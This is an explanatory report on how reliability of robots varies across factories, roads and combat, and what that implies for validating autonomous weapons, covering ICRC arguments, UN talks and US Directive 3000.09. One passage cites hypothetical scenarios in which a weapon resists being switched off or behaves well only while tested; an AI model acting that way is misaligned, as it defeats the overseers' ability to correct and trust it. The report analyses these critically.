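# How reliable robots are in factories, on roads and in combat, and what this means for autonomous weapons

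## What reliability means, and why it depends on a robot's surroundings

Robots in factories, on public roads and in war all have to recognise objects and act on them. An industrial robot arm in a fenced cell finds a metal bracket on a conveyor belt and picks it up. A driverless car at a junction has to pick out a cyclist among parked vans and let her pass. An armed drone over a contested town searches for a tank and dives on whatever its software classifies as one.

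Even if a factory arm, a self-driving car and an autonomous weapon carried much the same cameras and image-recognition software, they would fail at very different rates because their surroundings differ. Brackets reach the arm in the same position, under the same lamp, thousands of times a shift. The car has to detect cyclists coming from any side and in any weather. The weapon has to find a tank whose crew has hidden it in a garage and may have left a plywood decoy two streets away.

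A failure rate therefore depends on both the robot and its surroundings. Factory engineers can arrange the surroundings to suit the machine, road authorities can do so only in part, and in combat an enemy tries to make the machine fail. People disagree about what this means for autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a person approving each one. Some of the disagreement arises because people use a few engineering terms loosely.

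### Reliability and its conditions

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task without failure, for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure, such as an hour, a mile or an engagement (one use of a weapon against one target). The rate means little without the unit and the kind of failure, since a dropped bracket and a worker's broken wrist both count as failures of a robot arm. Suppose an arm drops one bracket in 10,000, and each pick is independent of the others. The probability of 1,000 picks without a drop is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. For 10,000 picks, it is about 37%.

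The stated conditions are the part people most often leave out. Take an imaginary recognition system that errs once in 10,000 uses in clear air and once in 50 in fog. Its overall failure rate is a weighted average:

overall failure rate = (share of uses in clear air × 1/10,000) + (share of uses in fog × 1/50)

The system makes about 3 errors per 10,000 uses in a place where 1% of uses fall in fog, and about 61 where 30% do. That is about twenty times as many errors from identical hardware and software. An engineer can reduce errors by improving the system's performance in fog or by keeping fog away from it. Factories mostly take the second approach. They are structured environments, arranged so that what the robot encounters varies little and is known beforehand.

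An enemy army that learns of the weakness will make smoke whenever the system flies, and the failure rate will then rise towards 1 in 50, even if natural fog is rare in the region.

Robots have been slow to move beyond orderly places, even where they face no enemy. Victoria University of Wellington's *Robotics at Robinson*, a research group's account of its own field, reports that autonomous mobile robots work mainly in warehouses, mining sites, electricity substations and similar places. The outdoor problems it lists are slippery ground, satellite positioning that drops out in dense forest or between tall buildings, and common sensors that give wrong readings in rain or fog. None of these problems involves anyone trying to make the robot fail, though the account gives no failure rates.

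Engineers write down the conditions in which a system is designed and approved to work, called its operating envelope. For driverless cars, the formal term is operational design domain. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. It often exposes a latent failure mode, a way of failing that is already in the system but that nobody has yet triggered or noticed. For example, if every training photograph of a tank showed it on grass, the software may rely partly on the grass to recognize tanks, and its makers may learn this only when it has to recognize tanks on rubble.

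*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), a position paper, warns that AI weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that poor, scarce or biased data may lead to unpredictable and harmful outcomes. Neither estimates how large these risks are.

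### Predictability, verification and validation

Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do in a given situation, including how it will fail. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) says that AI should do what people expect of it, for reasons they can understand. But UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced his study, acknowledged "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable.

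Predictability is a different property from reliability, as two hypothetical drones illustrate. Drone A attacks the wrong object once in 1,000 engagements, and nobody can find a pattern in its errors. It might attack a bus one time and a water tank the next. Drone B attacks the wrong object once in five engagements, always when a low sun shines into its camera. Drone B is unreliable, but its crew knows exactly when to distrust it, whereas the rare failures of the reliable Drone A are unpredictable.

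Over a hundred engagements at random hours, Drone A is much better than Drone B. But if the sun explains all of Drone B's errors, its crew can avoid using it at dawn and dusk and have a drone that hardly ever fails. When failures are predictable, people can define an operating envelope, the conditions in which the weapon works reliably, and use it only in those conditions. They can't do this for Drone A, so whoever launches it accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will hit something no one could have predicted.

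Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, while validation means checking that it does what its users need in real use. A specification might require a drone to find 95% of tanks in daylight at two kilometres over open ground. A drone could meet that specification and still be of little use in a town full of garages, tractors and burnt-out hulls. Armed forces therefore rely on operational testing, in which ordinary users try the system in conditions as close as possible to those they expect.

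Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, sets a demanding standard for testing, at least on paper. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), testers must ensure that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic environments, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. It is less clear than this wording suggests whether any test can supply such an adversary. The weapon must also be tested again if machine learning or anything else changes the system's operating state.

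### Three settings on six points

The comparison below depends partly on whether a machine has a safe state, a condition it can enter when the right action is uncertain and in which it does no further harm.

| | Factory cell | Public road | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the surroundings? | The factory's owner | Road authorities, in part | Neither side fully; each tries to deny control to the other |
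| How much do they vary? | Little, within known limits | A great deal, though lanes, signs and traffic rules recur | A great deal, and tactics change during the fighting |
| Are other agents present? | Seldom; a fence keeps people out | Almost always | Almost always, often including civilians |
| Is any of them hostile? | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Does a safe state exist? | Yes: stop the arm | Usually: pull over, though a stopped car can itself be a hazard | Sometimes: break off the attack, which may leave one's own side exposed |
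| How much data on failures comes back? | Nearly all; the robot and the part are still there | Much, from vehicle logs and crash reports | Little; the weapon is often gone and the enemy may hold the ground |

The US directive tries to give autonomous weapons a safe state by requiring a system that cannot complete an engagement as its commander intended to break it off or ask the operator. A drone hunting tanks may only miss a target if it breaks off, but a ship may be lost if the gun defending it against an incoming missile holds fire. The rule also depends on the system detecting that something is wrong, and a latent failure mode may give no sign. If the software assigns a bus a 99% probability of being a tank, that result gives the system no signal to break off.

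Combat destroys much of the evidence about failures, but institutions also fail to collect some of it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment. The ten projects, out of more than 300, included some at an early stage and some that were not weapons, so the survey cannot establish a general rate. Still, an army that does not monitor its systems will have little evidence to learn from, even when it can recover the wreckage.

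### Four kinds of failure

A change of setting affects some failures much more than others, which is a reason to keep them apart.

The most familiar kind of failure is hardware breakdown, such as a seized joint, a dead battery or a cracked lens. Load, heat, dust and shock make these faults more likely. Engineers can reproduce much of this stress in a test chamber, so they can often estimate in advance how much more often a robot will break down in a harsher place. Breakdowns also tend to affect one machine at a time.

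Perception errors are a worse problem. The parts work, but the software misidentifies what it detects, taking a reflection for a bracket or a tractor for a tank. A small change in the scene, such as a new pattern of camouflage net, can make a rare error common. And because every copy of a drone runs the same software, a decoy that fools one will probably fool the rest. The calculation for the robot arm above assumed that failures were independent, which is not true against a competent enemy.

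A planning error occurs when a system identifies the objects around it correctly but takes the wrong action. These errors become more common as the number of other agents increases and as those agents have more freedom to respond. A factory arm follows a path that an engineer has checked, while a car's software has to estimate whether a cyclist will give way. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The software might recognise every tank in the area, but it would still be unclear whether a lone tank belonged to the group that the commander approved, or whether the swarm had any authority to go looking for it.

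The last kind is error in communication between human and machine. An operator misreads a display, an instruction arrives too late, or the machine gives no warning that its classification is doubtful. A factory worker usually has time to press a stop button, but a drone operator may have only seconds to react and a jammed radio link. Designers have responded to jamming by making drones less dependent on the link. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators still chose the final target groups, but according to Just Security the drones could adjust their flight and identify targets after losing radio contact. This design reduces failures caused by a lost link, but nobody can catch an error of perception or planning that the drone makes after losing contact.

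### What counts as an autonomous weapon

American policy classifies weapons by the operator's role, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose its targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A human-supervised autonomous weapon does the same while operators watch it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself to a target chosen by a person is therefore semi-autonomous. The Congressional Research Service notes that the directive forbids none of these categories. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the US government has deliberately kept the meaning of "appropriate"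 flexible.

By this definition, autonomous weapons arguably existed by the early 1990s, when Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters, as Just Security points out. Newer systems are harder to classify. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack. The same aircraft could count as autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on its operators' orders. The definition's wording may also change, since the White House told the Pentagon in 2026 to review and update the directive within 90 days.

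States have not agreed on an international definition of lethal autonomous weapons, but they are closer to one than before. Their talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms judged excessively harmful or indiscriminate. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript, records that the treaty's expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, including a "characterization" of these weapons. Sari (2026) quotes the chair's formulation, in which such a system combines one or more weapons with technology that lets it identify, select and engage a target without its human operator taking part.

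Shortly before the adoption, the chair called this a working characterisation and said that it depends on what a system can do, according to another unofficial United Nations transcript. Turkey stated for the record that it regards the text as descriptive and not binding on future understandings. If capability is the test, the Altius may well fall within the UN wording even though its American users operate it as a semi-autonomous weapon.

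Negotiators at the UN talks on autonomous weapons bargained over the vocabulary of reliability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version of the talks' report dropped its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it is not a neutral source. By the chair's account, the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which is most of what predictability means.

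In November 2026 the treaty's members gave themselves two years to develop an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Russia has said it sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. The US government argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

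People can agree that combat is the hardest of the three settings and still disagree about whether, and how, anyone may use autonomous weapons. Some critics conclude that nobody can validate these weapons for combat. Others think testers can validate them for defined uses, and a third camp would field them early and correct them in use.

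## The case that weapons cannot be validated for combat

Several critics of autonomous weapons supply parts of this argument. Put together in its strongest form, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To validate a weapon, testers need conditions that represent those in which soldiers will use it.
2. Nobody can list the conditions of combat beforehand, or draw a fair sample of them, because the enemy changes them on purpose.
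3. Software that has learned its task from examples can fail in untested conditions in ways that nobody foresees.
4. Nobody can undo a wrong engagement.
5. Therefore no test programme can justify letting such a weapon choose its own targets.

The first premise follows almost directly from what validation means, so the argument depends mainly on the second. Suppose that ten features of a scene, such as light, weather, ground and camouflage, affect a drone's recognition software, and that each can take five values. That makes about 9.8 million combinations (5 to the power of 10), and 1,000 trials could cover only about one in 10,000 of them. Such low coverage would not by itself make a test programme fail. If there were a stable population of battles to draw from, testers could sample combinations at random, as pollsters sample voters.

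There is no such population, because the enemy helps decide what the next battle looks like. It can make a weapon's worst conditions common, as the army in the fog example did by making smoke, or introduce a condition that no test included, such as a new kind of decoy.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, makes a similar argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It considers autonomous weapons "inherently less reliable" in armed conflict because hacking, false signals, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons are more common there than in peacetime. This is a good reason to expect peacetime tests to overstate a weapon's reliability, but the ICRC gives no failure rates to show by how much.

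*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the fullest technical statement of the third premise. Developers commonly split one dataset at random, train the software on one part and test it on the other. A good score shows that the software can handle similar data, but not that it can handle distribution shift, where conditions differ from those in the dataset, such as when the enemy changes uniforms. Colijn and Podar also doubt that better evaluations would solve the problem, since "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure".

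Colijn and Podar list many risks but offer little evidence for them. Their scenarios are invented. In one, a system told to reduce the sound of gunfire attacks building sites and fireworks. In others, the weapon resists being switched off, or behaves well only while people are testing it. A drone that only sorts images into tanks and other objects could kill the wrong people without doing any of this. Distribution shift is a more ordinary danger and supports the premise better. Even then, Colijn and Podar mostly show that a well-tested system *may* fail badly. To reach their conclusion, they also need some claim about how likely such a failure is, or about what to do when nobody knows how likely it is.

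The fourth premise is true of every weapon, and of a fatal car crash. It raises the standard of proof, but it doesn't show that tests can never meet that standard. To reach the conclusion, a critic has to add that a risk nobody can estimate is unacceptable when lives depend on it. Tests cannot settle whether such a risk is acceptable, and critics usually turn to law or ethics for an answer.

### What the critics ask for

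The ICRC bases its argument on international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. This law prohibits weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military target or whose effects they cannot limit. A weapon must be capable of lawful use in all normal or expected circumstances. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon is "tantamount to blind firing" if people cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do. It is most worried about software that keeps learning after launch, and about swarms whose members interact in ways nobody designed. In its paper's summary, the ICRC calls opaque weapons "potentially" indiscriminate by nature, but in the body it drops the qualifier for some of them.

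The person who launches an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when. The ICRC interprets the law as therefore requiring that person to judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. The ICRC says this is possible only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings, which implies that it is sometimes possible.

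Since 2021 the ICRC has therefore asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants human supervision and limits on targets, area, duration and scale, and on use where civilians are present. The case for banning weapons that target people is partly ethical, so better test results would not remove it.

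Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, put more weight on human control than on testing. Human Rights Watch has legal, ethical, accountability and security concerns about autonomous weapons, and objected when negotiators cut a reference to ethics from the draft UN text. A weapon that passed every conceivable test would address only some of these concerns. The campaigners still see a use for testing. *Box IV* (2026), a Stop Killer Robots statement to the UN talks, asks for the draft's section on legal reviews and testing to become part of a binding treaty.

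Arthur Holland Michel's work for UNIDIR supports the premises more than the conclusion. He warns of latent failure modes but does not call for a ban. He asks how much predictability and understanding a particular use requires, and how armed forces might obtain them. Colijn and Podar don't call for a ban either, although they write that "we can't reliably control" these weapons. They end by asking for a global consensus and for oversight that adapts as the systems change.

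People often conflate three conclusions that need different support: a ban on all autonomous weapons, a ban on unpredictable ones, and limits on the places, times and targets for any use of them.

This argument justifies a total ban only if its second premise holds for every use, including a gun that defends a warship in an empty ocean. Otherwise, the case for a total ban must rest on a separate moral objection to machines that choose targets. None of the organisations above asks for a total ban in these documents. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots want negotiations to start from a UN text that would regulate autonomous weapons but leave some lawful.

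A ban on unpredictable weapons needs a way to tell which weapons are unpredictable, and the word "sufficiently" does not provide one. Of the two hypothetical drones described earlier, Drone A, whose rare errors follow no pattern, seems more likely to be banned than Drone B, which fails often but only when the sun is low. A defender of the ban could answer that Drone B's crew can choose not to fly it when the sun is low, while nobody knows how to make Drone A safer. That is a fair answer, but it holds only if the crew actually grounds Drone B at those times.

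Limits on use have the firmest support because they weaken the second premise instead of relying on it. They are in effect a legally binding operating envelope. If a weapon can attack only warships, in a marked area of sea, for two hours, testers can list far more of what it will encounter. The enemy can still try to deceive it, but there are fewer civilians for it to hit by mistake.

### Weapons that armies already accept

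The five steps, taken at face value, would rule out too much. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one whose sensors trigger an attack on anything that matches a general target profile, with or without AI. This definition covers mines, some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target), the automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and the similar systems that protect tanks.

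Navies have used anti-missile guns for years, and the ICRC does not propose to abolish them. Yet no navy has tested its guns in every condition they will meet, enemies design missiles to get past them, and nobody can recall the shells once they are fired. Ordinary artillery is also a problem for the argument, because a gunner can only estimate the probability that a shell will land in a given place, and cannot know who will walk into the target area while it is in the air.

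The objection from artillery is easier to answer. A shell usually errs by landing some distance from the point the gunner chose, and the spread follows physical laws that are the same on a test range and in war. An error of recognition can send an autonomous weapon to a different object, perhaps kilometres from the intended one. According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the ICRC also contrasts an autonomous weapon with a bullet that has a predictable path.

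The ICRC finds it hard to accept that a commander could rely on probabilities based on the inputs that a swarm's designers expect. The better reason for this objection is that an enemy can supply inputs the designers did not expect. Relying on probabilities can't be unacceptable in itself, since commanders also rely on them when they use artillery.

Automatic guns need a different answer, because limits on their use make up for what the tests cannot show. The ICRC observes that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and nearly all have a supervisor who can intervene, though it is uncertain whether supervisors can do so effectively in the seconds available. The third premise also relies on an engineering difference. An engineer can read the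 rule that makes a gun fire at anything small, fast and approaching, but nobody can tell by inspecting a trained image classifier what it will do with a new decoy.

This reply preserves much of the argument but not its general conclusion. If limits can make a naval gun acceptable, they might do the same for a weapon with learned software, provided that the limits hold and that testers can check the software within them. Anyone who wants to loosen the limits would then have to justify it. The ICRC worries that armed forces are already loosening them, by widening the range of targets and situations and by developing more autonomous weapons for attack.

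A pressure mine is about as predictable as a machine can be, since it explodes when enough weight presses on it, but its effects are hard to predict because nobody knows who will step on it years later. Armies used mines with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons, with what the ICRC calls "unacceptable humanitarian consequences", and many states eventually agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. A rule that covered only opaque software would therefore miss one of the most harmful autonomous weapons ever used. The rule has to cover a weapon's effects, which depend on where and for how long it operates.

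### The UN talks after the November 2026 conference

Negotiators in Geneva have changed their minds about the word "predictable" at least twice in a year. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the treaty's expert group as of that December, contained neither "predictable" nor "reliable", but it prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. Under the draft, states were also to restrict types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, and to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters by learning in the field. Testing was to include realistic simulations.

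By July 2026 the draft had become more demanding. It required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable", which the ICRC welcomed in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The draft also called for tests in realistic and variable environments, and kept the ban on use where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects.

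The ICRC wanted to add a ban on weapons that target people and a restriction to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target while they are on board, but it may be back in civilian service when the weapon strikes, so the attack could be wrong even if recognition software identified the bus correctly.

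In September the expert group adopted its report without the references to predictability and reliability. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, Austria told a later meeting that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Human Rights Watch says the final version also dropped references to design and development but kept restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

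The ban on use where effects cannot be anticipated seems to have survived. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey on the last day listed paragraph 32, which had contained that ban in the July draft, among the paragraphs it understood to restate existing obligations. A ban on use is weaker than the ban on design that the ICRC seeks, because an army could still build and stockpile a weapon that it cannot predict well. Each commander would then have to judge, at the time of use, whether the weapon's effects are foreseeable enough.

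Support for a treaty had grown by then. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the conventional weapons treaty, a majority of its members. Anews, citing the ICRC, reports that 163 states backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee in October to negotiate an instrument.

But the treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Austria and six other countries proposed opening negotiations on rules for these weapons, but AP reports that the effort did not succeed at the review conference, which ended on 21 November. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". The expert group has until 2028 to recommend whether the planned instrument should become a binding protocol. Turkey had said in September that the group's work should not be a step towards such a protocol.

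## The case that weapons can be validated for defined uses

Supporters of a second view accept that nobody can validate a weapon for all of combat, but they argue that this is unnecessary because an army could validate it for one defined use and forbid all others. The army would specify the type of target, the place, how long the weapon may stay active, and the countermeasures it must withstand. These limits form the weapon's operating envelope.

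The weapon in the earlier example may attack only warships, in a marked area of sea, for two hours. Suppose it is a drone that must also withstand the decoys and jammers the enemy has used so far. The earlier calculation gave about 9.8 million combinations for a scene with ten features, each with five possible values. If the limits on target, place and time fix six of those features at a single value, the other four give only 625 combinations (5 to the power of 4). A programme of 1,000 trials could then cover every combination at least once, though one trial of each would not show that failures are rare.

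Some of these limits are much easier to enforce than others. A timer can end the mission after two hours. Software can compare the drone's position with a map, although false satellite signals may make that position wrong. The limit on targets depends on the recognition software, the part people have most reason to doubt. A commander can refuse to launch in fog but can't enforce the limit on countermeasures, because the enemy chooses them and may use a decoy that nobody on the commander's side has seen.

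So the critics' main point still holds within the defined use, and the other limits can only reduce the harm when the enemy succeeds. A drone that falls for a decoy over empty sea will probably just be wasted, but in a crowded port it might hit a ferry. The case for validating weapons is therefore much stronger for some uses than for others, and it always depends on the army staying within the limits.

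### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The United States has written much of this view into policy. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires military AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses", and testers must check its safety and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. Commanders must use a weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval.

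The testing rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however they are procured. Testers must look for behaviour that nobody designed, try to hack the software, and confirm that any AI is as robust as its design requires. After initial operational testing, they must check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features.

The directive defines failure broadly, counting jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" as causes. A drone that attacks the wrong ship because of a decoy has therefore failed. This definition is stricter than a specification that covers only good weather and an enemy that does not use deception. But the directive only calls for the Pentagon to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It sets no numerical limit and assigns a senior research official to oversee work on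 minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

Testing against an adaptive adversary, which the directive requires, is also limited because the countermeasures need only be "realistic and practicable". In practice, this means countermeasures that testers can think of and afford to stage.

One provision allows for problems that tests miss. Before the Pentagon fields a weapon that needs senior approval, tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later. This is sensible, but it creates a tension within the policy, because each correction should also be tested and an army under attack will want it at once.

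In addition to the tests, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already required a senior review before development and again before fielding. Under the 2023 version, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, conduct the review before development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The reviewers must verify, among other things, that the weapon's design limits its engagements in time and area, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that testing has covered possible enemy action.

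An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change beyond what the earlier approval covered. This list is close to the four-part envelope described above, plus software.

Many weapons are exempt from the review. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against objects, and supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects. This last group includes most of the automatic guns discussed earlier. The directive does not cover mines at all.

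The Pentagon's deputy secretary may waive the review in cases of "urgent military need" if any of the four senior officials asks. By its wording, the waiver leaves the testing rules and the separate duty of legal review in force. But senior officials use the review to confirm that somebody has done the tests, so a waiver removes that check when commanders are most impatient.

It is hard to tell how well the review works because there are no known cases to judge it by. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the risks and cited a 2019 report, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through the review. Developers may have avoided weapons that would need review, or designed them to fit the exemptions.

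The 2023 revision of the directive did not change much. Breaking Defense reported that it grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on development. Michael Horowitz, who headed the relevant Pentagon office, told reporters at the time that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

### The order of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year afterwards (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had no fixed revision cycle before this.

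No new text had become public by 2 December 2026. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, but the 2023 version remains the latest that outsiders can examine.

The memorandum requires that military AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but does not say how the directive's testing rules should change. It defines reliability in roughly the sense used here, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. Testers who applied the definition of robustness would have to find out how badly a weapon behaves just outside those conditions, where an enemy will try to push it.

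The same memorandum gave intelligence and defence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. It also called for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

Reactions to the order differed. *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's summary on Mondaq, says the update could radically change American policy. Horowitz, now out of government, was calmer, telling NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he had drafted the current version to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons.

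Congress may write part of the policy into law. NOTUS reports that a Senate defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress. This would matter more than another general demand for rigour, because outsiders currently have little information for comparing test results with failures in use. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June.

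### Legal review of new weapons

Many states also have a legal duty to examine a weapon before they use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires each member to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty lasts from the weapon's study or development until its adoption. The article prescribes no method, and states need not publish their conclusions.

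The United States has not joined the protocol, but its directive requires similar legal reviews. Lawyers conduct a preliminary review before development and complete another before fielding. Modified weapons also need legal review, which matters for software that engineers keep retraining.

To do this work, a lawyer needs test results as well as the text of a treaty. For the warship-hunting drone, she needs to know how often it confuses a warship with a ferry, in what weather, and whether it stops when its two hours are up. If testers flew it only in clear weather, their figures support approval only for clear weather. A legal approval therefore has to state the operating envelope, or it may cover uses that nobody examined.

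Under the ICRC's standard, a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all normal or expected circumstances. This fits the argument for defined uses fairly well, because an army can narrow the expected circumstances by forbidding use in any others. But it can't honestly do so if it knows that its soldiers will ignore the restriction in a crisis.

Legal reviews can also be too quick. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 to field counter-drone weapons faster. It says lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. That may be enough time for a gun that shoots at small aircraft over a military base but far too little for a new recognition system. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent,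 2026) reports that Hegseth later issued a corrected copy, so some details may have changed.

### How testers build up the evidence

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) collects methods for the tests that come before operational testing, as non-binding advice to testers. It states that "black box" components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios, which is most of the critics' third premise. The guidebook adds that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, incomplete or untestable. This is a problem for validating weapons for defined uses, because a test can't show that a weapon is safe within limits that nobody has properly defined.

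The warship-hunting drone can illustrate the main steps, with invented numbers.

Testers first split the mission into functions. The drone has to reach the area, detect ships, classify them, check that an attack is within its limits, and attack or break off. If each of the five functions works 98% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole mission succeeds about 90% of the time (0.98⁵).

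Splitting the mission also shows which failures are dangerous. A drone that never reaches the area wastes money, while one that classifies a ferry as a warship may kill hundreds of people. The second failure deserves far more of the test budget, even if both are equally common. But haze may spoil detection and classification together, so testers can't rely on the multiplication alone and have to test the whole mission as well.

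Testing then proceeds in rounds. The recognition software might first run on recorded images, then in a simulator, then aboard a cheap substitute aircraft, and later on the drone itself. After each round, engineers fix the problems they found, and testers repeat the earlier tests to see whether the fixes broke anything else. Evidence accumulates across rounds as long as the software has not changed so much that the old results no longer apply.

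Most of the tests are simulated. A computer can run 100,000 attacks overnight, varying the light, the waves and the angle of approach, and search for combinations in which the drone does badly. Testers then fly a much smaller number of live trials, which should include some of the combinations that looked worst. Suppose the simulator predicts that the drone will misclassify 2% of ships in low sun, but in live trials the drone misclassifies 10%. If chance can't account for the gap, the simulator is missing something, perhaps glare on the lens. Testers should then put little trust in its other predictions for low sun until engineers have corrected it and testers have checked it against new flights.

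The guidebook also recommends adversarial testing, in which testers play the enemy and try to deceive the system. This is the most direct answer to the critics, and probably the hardest part to do well. A test team may have a few weeks and a fixed budget, while an enemy has the whole war to find ways to deceive the system and may have captured a few drones to practise on.

Testers should also record what happens inside the software, which the guidebook calls cognitive instrumentation. The drone might score perfectly in trials because it had learned to recognise the naval pier where the warships were moored, just as the software that recognised tanks relied partly on grass. A record of which parts of the image influenced each classification could reveal this error before the drone missed a warship at sea or mistook a ferry at a naval pier for a warship.

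Engineers can enforce some limits without relying on the learned software. In runtime assurance, a second, simpler program monitors the learned software as it runs and overrides it if it breaks a rule. For the drone, this program could cancel any attack outside the permitted area or time. They can check a few hundred lines of ordinary code far more thoroughly than a neural network. The second program cannot tell a warship from a ferry, but it limits where and when confusing the two could lead to an attack.

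The last step is to monitor the weapon in use. For weapons that need senior approval, the directive requires monitoring that can detect changes in surroundings, data and use that might cause failures. If the enemy adopts a new camouflage pattern, for example, the drone should go back for more tests. The survey of Pentagon AI projects described earlier suggests that such monitoring can't be assumed. The defined-use argument depends heavily on it, because without monitoring nobody will notice when the conditions of the war no longer match those the weapon was validated for.

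### Agentic AI and the limits of these methods

These methods suit a system that changes little between testing and battle, but agentic AI often changes more. An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps and chooses which tools to use and which sources to consult. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices, identifies eight assumptions behind them, and concludes that agents weaken all eight.

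Three of the assumptions are that testers can put bounds on the system's behaviour, describe its inputs, and specify a fixed set of other systems it connects to. But an agent partly creates its own inputs by deciding where to look, and it may gain new tools or helper agents after certification.

Another three concern stability: that the system behaves similarly when testers repeat a trial, that test results stay valid over time, and that the system keeps the same objective. Repeated trials can give different results because each step of an agent's work affects the next. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independent of the other steps, it will complete 20 steps without an error only about 82% of the time. In practice, an early mistake can also cause later ones. An agent with a memory changes as it works, so the one that officers use in March may differ from the one that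 testers approved in January, even if nobody has updated it.

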